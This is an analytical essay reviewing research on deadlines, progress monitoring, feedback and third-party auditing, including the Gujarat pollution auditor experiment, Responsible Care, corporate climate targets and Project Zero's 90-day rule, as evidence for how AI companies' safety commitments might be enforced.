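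These results are no longer usable. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) had analysed the original data from the proofreading study in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. Of the 20 people with a single final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who found the same number of errors in each of the three documents. The difference between weekly deadlines and a single one was implausibly large, with a d of 2.5, compared with about 1.8 for the difference in height between men and women. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated the data, and they also found evidence of manipulated grades in the classroom study.

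Klaus Wertenbroch said he had never had access to the data. He accepted that much or all of it was false and asked for the retraction. Dan Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

The replication that prompted the new analysis found no benefit from deadlines. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants and doubled the payments and penalties. People with weekly deadlines submitted 52% of their tasks, slightly more than the other groups, but the difference could have been chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in errors found, days late or earnings. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people the year before gave virtually the same results.

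The replication rules out the large effect that the original paper reported, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original effect estimates, which were far too large. With about 41 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would miss a true effect of d = 0.3 roughly three times in four.

Two other experiments that Hyndman and Bisin describe suggest that deadlines can do harm. In 2011 Burger, Charness and Lynham offered students $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log around 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In their own earlier experiment, published in 2020, Bisin and Hyndman gave people tasks that they could not submit late or half-finished. People with deadlines completed fewer tasks than people without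 them. The researchers attribute this to people with deadlines leaving the work until shortly before it was due and then finding it harder than they had expected.

That pattern partly fits the postponement model, which predicts a rush just before the due date. But in the model, people know how long a task will take. Someone who underestimates a task and starts it at the last moment will miss the deadline, and then has no reason to finish if late work earns no credit. This is another reason to give safety teams a legitimate way to extend a deadline.

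The proofreading experiments also leave out the benefit of finishing safety work early. Hyndman and Bisin conclude that intermediate deadlines lead people to finish tasks earlier, though not to perform better overall. A corrected document was worth the same to participants on day 7 as on day 21, but a safety control protects people from the day it starts working. If a team completes three fixes on days 7, 14 and 21, the hazards last a combined 42 days (7 + 14 + 21), compared with 63 days if it completes all three on day 21. A deadline can reduce risk even if it doesn't change how much work people eventually finish, as long as it doesn't make them give up.

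### Deciding when and where to act

A deadline sets when a task should be finished but not when anyone will start it. Psychologists have tested plans called implementation intentions, which take the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the first half specifies when and where the person will act, and the second half specifies how. The situation then acts as a reminder, so the person doesn't have to decide again each time. A safety team's plan might be "If the monthly test report shows a failed control, then I will book an engineer before I leave the office that day."

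*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans, involving more than 8,000 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.65. That would put the average planner ahead of about 74% of people without a plan. An update, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024), covers 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

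Plans can do less for a reluctant organisation because their effect depends on motivation. A plan helps someone who wants to do a task but forgets it or never gets round to starting. It does little when the obstacle is a rival's head start or a manager who has refused the budget. Plans are therefore most likely to help with small, inexpensive tasks that everyone supports, such as moving the lock at Geismar each time the exchangers swapped roles.

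### Tracking progress, in public and in private

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 randomised studies, with 19,951 participants, that encouraged some people to monitor their progress towards a goal. Most of the goals concerned health, such as losing weight, exercising more or controlling blood sugar. Monitoring improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of d = 0.40.

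That average may be too high, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. A standard correction for missing studies reduced it to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues thought this reduction was too large, because the method can overcorrect when results vary widely between studies, as they did here. The 70 studies with at least 35 people in each group averaged 0.33. The true effect is probably small to medium.

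The studies differed in who saw the results, which makes them the nearest experimental evidence on public tracking.

| Who saw the progress | Studies | Effect on reaching the goal (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, as it happened | 3 | 0.55 | −0.16 to 1.26 |
| Someone who received a report | 95 | 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| Only the person concerned | 14 | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

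Reporting progress to somebody was associated with a larger effect than keeping it private. But the table provides no good evidence that full publicity works better than reporting to one person. Only three studies tested public monitoring, and the range of plausible effects includes zero. "Public" also meant something like being weighed in front of a weight-loss class, which is quite different from a company posting a missed deadline for journalists and customers to read.

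Each study randomly assigned its own participants, but the rows compare different studies, and whether a study used reporting was not random. The studies may also have differed in their goals, their participants or the amount of help they offered. The same caution applies to the finding that monitoring worked better in studies that included action planning (0.50) than in those that did not (0.34).

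The effect of monitoring also depended on what people monitored. Monitoring a behaviour, such as snacking, had a large effect on that behaviour (0.79) but no reliable effect on results such as weight (0.14). Monitoring results improved them (0.62) but had no reliable effect on any particular behaviour (0.17). In safety work, this is a reason to track a measure of the hazard, such as the number of attacks that get past a model's safeguards in a repeated test, as well as closed items.

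Monitoring can backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues cite, people asked to measure their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent longer in the sun, used less protection and got more sunburn than people without a meter. The meter may have reassured them, as a page of completed tasks might reassure a company's managers.

### Feedback to doctors and nurses

In healthcare, audit and feedback means measuring how professionals work, comparing it with a standard and giving them the result. It resembles the tracking of safety work more closely than a dieter's diary does, because someone else does the measuring and the people measured are at work. The 2026 edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most recipients were doctors, and the feedback was most often about prescribing and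 ordering tests.

With feedback, the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended standard rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors followed a guideline for 60 patients in every 100, feedback would raise that to about 66. When every outcome counted equally, the median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of outcomes didn't improve. Many trials combined feedback with training or reminders, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

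Targets and action plans appeared to help. Feedback had larger effects when it compared people with top performers or a benchmark, and when it came with specific advice on how to improve. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no significant difference, and neither did involving them in writing the action plan. The evidence for peer comparison is stronger than the evidence for action plans, because some trials randomly assigned people to feedback with or without a peer comparison. For action plans, Cochrane mainly had to compare results across separate trials.

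Such comparisons between trials can change as evidence accumulates. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* reports that an earlier edition linked repeated feedback with larger effects. The 2026 edition links it with smaller ones. This evidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing between a monthly and a yearly safety report.

### Indirect evidence on named owners

None of these experiments tested making one person, instead of a whole department, answerable for a task. The closest finding is that feedback had larger effects in trials that measured each recipient's own work than in trials that measured a team's. *Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups* cites other research in which individual feedback made people more willing to accept the results and plan a response. Both findings fit Darley and Latané's idea that people feel less responsible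 when they are in a group.

But giving people individual feedback is different from making them owners of a task. A doctor is already responsible for the prescriptions she signs, and feedback only tells her how she is doing. It may work because figures about her own patients are more useful to her than a hospital average, not because she feels more accountable. A named owner of a safety task often takes on work that would otherwise belong to nobody, and may depend on colleagues who report to someone else.

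A company could directly and inexpensively test whether giving a recommendation to one person, rather than a department, makes it more likely to be carried out. It could take 40 accepted recommendations, randomly choose 20 to assign to one person each, assign the rest to departments, and set the same deadlines for both groups. An inspector who did not know who was responsible for each recommendation would then check which were in place. A test with 40 recommendations could detect only a large difference, so several companies might need to pool their results.

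### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on independent verification took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit there. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and can lose their certificates for false reports, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee directly.

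Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At random, they placed 233 under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

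1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

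Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did, according to UChicago Urban Labs. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

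In an independent survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. That is a small effect by the usual convention, but the cuts were concentrated among the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

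### Why an auditor paid by the plant reports differently

An auditor whom the plant chooses and pays has two reasons to report low readings. A reputation for leniency attracts clients, because plants can switch auditors. An auditor who knows in advance what the report will conclude can also save money by not measuring. The fees suggest that auditors often skipped the measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the estimated cost of a full audit for most plants.

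Duflo and colleagues estimated that visiting a plant and having the samples analysed added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. The table gives a rough calculation of the auditor's incentives, with that amount subtracted from the fee for an auditor who does the work.

| Who pays | Income if the auditor skips the readings | Income if the auditor takes them |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 24,000 | −2,000 |
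| The central fund, first year | 45,000 | 19,000 |
| The central fund, second year | 35,000, if among the least accurate quarter | 26,500, if among the most accurate half |

On these figures, auditors lost money on honest work under the old system, even if the plant did not object to the result. Under the new one, honest work paid reasonably well, but skipping the readings would still have paid better in the short run. Something besides the fee must have persuaded auditors to do the work, most likely the fear that repeated readings would expose them and lose them future work. With a 20% chance of a repeat visit to each plant, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance that inspectors will visit at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

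Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under the two systems, so it was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors. The auditors had professional training and a certificate, but these did not keep them honest when their clients could replace them.

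The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If inspectors repeat readings but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win clients by being lenient. If somebody else assigns the auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to take samples. If auditors are paid more but nobody repeats their readings, they can still take bribes. This reasoning is persuasive, but a cheaper version with only two or three parts might work almost as well.

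Plants also avoided audits altogether about as often under the new system as under the old one. In each year, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no report.

### From clinics and factories to a product launch

The studies of plans, monitoring and feedback are a poor guide to whether any of these devices would persuade a company to delay a profitable product until its safety work was finished, because most participants already wanted the result or could easily change their behaviour. A doctor who learns that she orders too many scans can order fewer the next day. In the team model, feedback might add 10 to the reasons for doing the work. That is enough if the team was 5 short of acting, but makes no difference if the company would lose 1,000 by delaying. Feedback and planning should therefore help more with routine safety tasks than with launch decisions.

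The deadline experiments also carry over badly to safety work because each participant worked alone, whereas a safety control may need engineers, lawyers and buyers to finish their parts in the right order. A shared date helps them coordinate and lets outsiders tell whether the work is late. The proofreading tasks tested neither benefit, so although the failed replication is a good reason to stop citing the 2002 study, it gives little reason to stop setting target dates for safety work.

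The Gujarat experiment is the most relevant of these because it studied businesses that saved money by leaving a hazard in place. The auditors' conflict of interest wasn't specific to textiles or India, and an AI company that hires its own auditor under the September 2026 accord creates the same one. Duflo and colleagues warn, however, that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. A large auditing firm with a valuable reputation may have more to lose from a false report than a small firm in Surat did, but it may also have more to lose from offending a large AI company.

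The Gujarat remedy would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms taking part in the first year, so random assignment was practical and no single client mattered much to an auditor. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and some already work for the companies they would be auditing. The companies could still pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose among the qualified auditors, which would at least prevent a company from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome report.

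Repeating an auditor's work might be easier with AI than with pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, while AI companies' frameworks lack limits that outsiders can verify. Two honest auditors could therefore get identical results and disagree about whether the company should release the model.

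Accurate reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. An AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which can delay a launch but shares the company's interest in going ahead. If the committee does nothing and the report stays private, the company has little reason to wait, even if the auditor is honest.

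## Voluntary programmes compared with and without deadlines or outside checks

Researchers can randomly assign auditors to factories, as they did in Gujarat, but companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme. A programme may look better than it is if careful companies are keener to join, or worse if companies with poor records join for protection. The reliability of studies of whole organisations therefore depends on how well they separate a programme's effects from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

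### Responsible Care on trust

The main trade association of the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and pace. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

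Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, taken from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their emissions. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. Without this adjustment, a large pesticide plant would always look worse than a small maker of industrial gases.

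Members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more, both because they worked in dirtier lines of business and because they emitted more than similar companies in the same line. A simple comparison of emissions would have made the programme look ineffective even if it had worked well. King and Lenox mainly compared rates of improvement, adjusting for starting emissions, size, visibility and line of business.

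They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much each group's yearly cut in emissions grew after 1989. The second and fourth rows compare each company or plant only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between those that joined and those that didn't.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
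| Companies | 10.8 percentage points | 1.7 points |
| Companies, each against its own record | 11.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Plants | 13.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Plants, each against its own record | 19.3 points | 10.7 points |

King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. The company figures support this, but in the plant figures members' rate of improvement did rise, though by less than that of other plants. Members lagged in all four rows, and none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance.

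That doesn't prove the programme made members worse. In another test, members fell behind other companies in their lines of business, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared with its own record. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming harm and more confident that membership brought no improvement.

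Non-members are also an imperfect comparison group, because the programme may have affected them too. Under its codes, members were supposed to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and the programme may have led campaigners to look harder at companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care could have reduced pollution while making its own members look slow to improve by comparison. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and so looked dirtier than they were.

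King and Lenox favour the explanation that some companies used the programme as cover. A member could point to it after an accident as evidence of good intentions, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which members had done the work. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of policies adopted for show, except that here a whole industry shared the policy.

### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Later research on roughly 3,000 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 dealt with self-selection differently. It used "instruments", factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the result. One was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such a company was in the programme because of an earlier decision, made for other reasons.

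Using this and similar instruments, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were around four years behind where they would otherwise have been.

The same method gave a very different result for accidents. Membership appeared to prevent about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The instrument this time was the pressure that pollution regulators put on a company, which made it more likely to join. The method works only if that pressure doesn't affect accidents in any other way, but a company that replaces leaking equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent a fire. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first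 estimate.

If both findings are right, the team model can explain them simply. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so B, its private benefit from prevention, is large. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people. A programme that shares good practice can help members with a problem they already want to solve, even if nobody checks on them, but it helps much less when they gain little from doing the work.

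### Responsible Care with outside auditors

By 2002 the association had several reasons to change the programme. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders gave the programme little credit and wanted independent oversight, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The law had also come to require most of what Responsible Care asked for. The share that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005.

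Because the change applied to every member at once, researchers could better test the effect of independent verification, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose members' emissions fall from 100 to 80 after certification begins, while other companies' fall from 100 to 85. Researchers would attribute the extra drop of 5 to certification, assuming that both groups' emissions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

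Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants, 821 in total, between 1996 and 2010. They also used instrumental variables, in case member companies differed from others in ways that affected the trend. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

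These results are discouraging for independent verification, but they don't show that the effect was zero. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large sample of plants can miss a moderate reduction. Members also knew before 2005 that auditors were coming. If they improved in advance, the comparison would understate the benefit, because some of it came before certification.

What the auditors checked may matter more than the statistics. Certification covers a company's management system, meaning its policies and procedures for setting goals and acting on them. A company can therefore have an excellent procedure for reducing emissions and still choose a modest target. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, independent auditors visit headquarters and individual facilities, and companies must renew their certificates every three years. The audit firms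 must meet the council's own criteria, and a national standards body monitors them, according to its *Illustrating Progress & Performance*. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured chimney emissions and other inspectors repeated their readings.

Since 2017 the association's members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39%, their greenhouse gas intensity by 14% and their hazardous air pollutant intensity by 6%, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025). Intensity means emissions relative to output, so total emissions can rise while it falls. A company that cut its intensity by 14% and raised its output by 20% would emit about 3% more than before (0.86 × 1.2 ≈ 1.03). The figures also lack the comparison with companies outside the programme that made the early results look so poor.

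Andrew King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need other things besides outside checks, including pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. The US nuclear industry faced such a threat. Its self-regulation body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the institute's success can't be credited entirely to the regulator's power.

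### When inspectors are nearby

Regulators may help companies keep voluntary promises through monitoring or threats. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tried to separate the two effects by studying US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had committed to police themselves went on to comply better with the law.

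Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This fits the competition explanation, because a company loses less by doing the work if its rivals face the same scrutiny. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel argue that heavy-handed enforcement can undermine an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply.

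The result on threats could also reflect which companies made promises. A company that promises to reform only after a regulator threatens it may mainly want the regulator to go away. Threats may therefore have attracted promises from companies that never intended to reform, rather than undermined the good intentions of others. Regulators also don't choose whom to inspect or threaten at random, so the facilities under the most pressure may already have differed from the rest.

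Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel regard this as a serious limit on self-regulation, since the organisations that most need to improve are the least likely to keep a promise to do so. They conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Responsible Care had no deadlines, but many companies have promised to cut their emissions by a stated amount by a stated year, and these promises can show what a deadline adds. In 2017, the airline Finnair announced that it would reduce the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Its financial statements in 2020 did not mention the target. Finnair had replaced it with targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News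 Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. Their data came from CDP, a nonprofit through which companies report their environmental performance. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, their earlier summary of the research, reports that 633 companies met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped reporting on them. The researchers call this last group "disappeared", and it includes companies that moved the goal to a later year.

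The researchers examined 117 of the companies that had promised to reduce their total emissions but had not reported an outcome. They estimated that 63% would have missed their targets, according to Columbia News Service. Among companies that reported an outcome, only 12% had failed. Not reporting an outcome was therefore a fairly good sign of failure, though far from a certain one.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
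|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported an outcome | 633 ÷ 721 | 88% |
| All companies, counting silence as failure | 633 ÷ 1,041 | 61% |
| All companies, if 37% of the silent ones succeeded | 751 ÷ 1,041 | 72% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because it applies the result for 117 companies to all 320. Even so, it is the best estimate available, and the success rate based on the companies' own reports is 16 percentage points higher.

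Even 72% may overstate the companies' efforts. The pandemic reduced travel and production in 2020, so some companies probably met a target for total emissions without doing all the work they had planned. The companies also chose their own targets, and many may have picked cuts they expected to make anyway. The study didn't compare them with similar companies that set no target, so it can't show whether promising cuts by a set date reduced emissions.

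The study by Lu and colleagues is better evidence on what happens to a company that misses a deadline. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports, and only 16 did so in plain terms such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. In two databases of business news, the researchers found coverage of three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them in their own reports, and no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

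New targets got wide coverage, but few articles reported whether companies met their targets. The researchers found 14 articles about the 633 successes, or about one for every 45 companies, compared with one for every 29 failures. These figures don't support the idea that journalists prefer good news.

Companies that missed their targets also faced no detectable penalty. Their share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly, and shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage and environmental ratings did not worsen significantly. Yet some ratings agencies had counted the announcement of a target in a company's favour. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without being measurably penalised for missing it, much as the theory of cheap talk would predict.

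The share-price result is weaker evidence than the rest. Companies reported their progress each year, so investors may have realised by 2018 or 2019 that a target would be missed, and the price would already have changed. The sample of 88 failures may also be too small to show a small effect. Neither objection explains the lack of press coverage or the unchanged ratings.

Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce in advance the date they will publish the outcome, as they do for their profits. Reporters and investors would then know when to look, and a company's failure to publish that day would be newsworthy. Lu and colleagues also want independent trackers to watch especially for targets that disappear. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus accounting professor at Stanford, prefers a financial penalty. He told Columbia News Service that where companies must pay a significant price for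 carbon, many of their targets immediately become more credible, because a company that misses one has to pay for the emissions it failed to cut.

### Software flaws and the 90-day rule

In software security, some outsiders set deadlines for companies and act when they are missed. Project Zero, a Google team formed in 2014, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's. It reports each flaw privately to the product's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the company misses the deadline, Google publishes the flaw anyway, which alerts customers to the risk but also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw.

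Companies don't opt in, which removes the usual self-selection problem. But Google chooses which products to examine and tends to pick those of large companies with plenty of engineers, so its record is a poor guide to how a small firm would respond.

Google counted 1,434 flaws from February 2015 to July 2019. Companies fixed 1,224 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 174 (12%) during a 14-day grace period, which Google offers when a fix is nearly ready. The other 36 (2.5%) missed both deadlines. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Google collected these figures and has an interest in showing that its rule works, but outsiders can check many of them because it publishes the reports.

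There is no comparison group of similar flaws that Google reported without a deadline, so the speed-up could partly reflect better tools for writing and distributing fixes. Still, the number of fixes that arrived in the two weeks after day 90 suggests that companies were timing their work to the deadline. The postponement model predicts that kind of bunching.

The rule can also do harm. A company in a hurry may release a fix that closes only one route to the flaw, and publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk. Google has adjusted its rule for both reasons. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days before publishing, even when a fix came early, to encourage more thorough fixes. In 2021 it added another 30 days before publishing technical details of flaws fixed on time, to give users time to install the update.

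In July 2025 Google began a trial of earlier public tracking. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a company, it publishes the company's name, the product and the date of the 90-day deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Anyone can then see the deadline before it passes.

### One deadline, binding for some and advice for others

A software fix only protects users once they install it. In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with a deadline for fixing each one. The directive behind the list normally gave two weeks for newly identified flaws and six months for older ones. Federal law requires civilian agencies to follow such directives, but the deadlines are only advice for companies, hospitals and local governments.

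This comparison is useful because federal agencies and other organisations have the same dates for fixing the same flaws, but only the agencies are required to do so. Bitsight, which rates organisations' computer security by scanning their systems from outside, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to meet the dates. The requirement is a plausible cause, but the agencies also get help and monitoring from CISA that a small business does not. Bitsight sells security services, and its scans can't detect systems hidden from the internet.

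Bitsight also found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. This gap is weak evidence that deadlines work. CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and a sensible organisation would fix those first even if the list had no dates. The median of 174 days is also many times longer than two weeks, so most organisations did not keep to CISA's timetable even for listed flaws.

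Software makers that signed CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge promised to work towards seven goals within a year. The pledge had 68 signatories at its launch in May 2024 and more than 250 by early 2025. One goal was to measurably increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The pledge was not legally binding and set no minimum increase, so a company that raised usage from 40% to 41% could say it had succeeded. Companies chose their own measures and reported their own progress, so there is no way to calculate a common completion rate. A signatory that published nothing would closely resemble the companies whose climate targets disappeared.

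| Date | Who set it | What followed a miss | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets for 2020 | Each company | No detectable penalty | 61% reported success |
| Project Zero's 90 days | Google | Publication of the flaw | 85% on time, 97% with the grace period |
| Exploited flaws, federal agencies | CISA | Breach of a legal duty | On time more often than others |
| Exploited flaws, everyone else | CISA | Nothing from CISA | Median of 174 days for all organisations |
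| Secure by Design | CISA, one year from signing | Nothing | No common measure |

Deadlines with a consequence for missing them have better records, but the tasks are very different. An engineer can often repair a software flaw in days, while an airline may need years and a new fleet to halve its emissions. Climate targets might have had a lower success rate than software fixes even with the same penalty. The comparison between federal agencies and other organisations avoids this problem, and the group with the binding deadline did better.

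Project Zero's method also depends on an outsider knowing about a flaw that the company wants to fix before anyone else learns of it. Google finds the flaw itself, so it knows what needs fixing, when the deadline period began and whether the fix works. An outsider who knows only that an AI company has promised a safeguard has much less to publish, and would first have to test the model or get access to the company's internal information.
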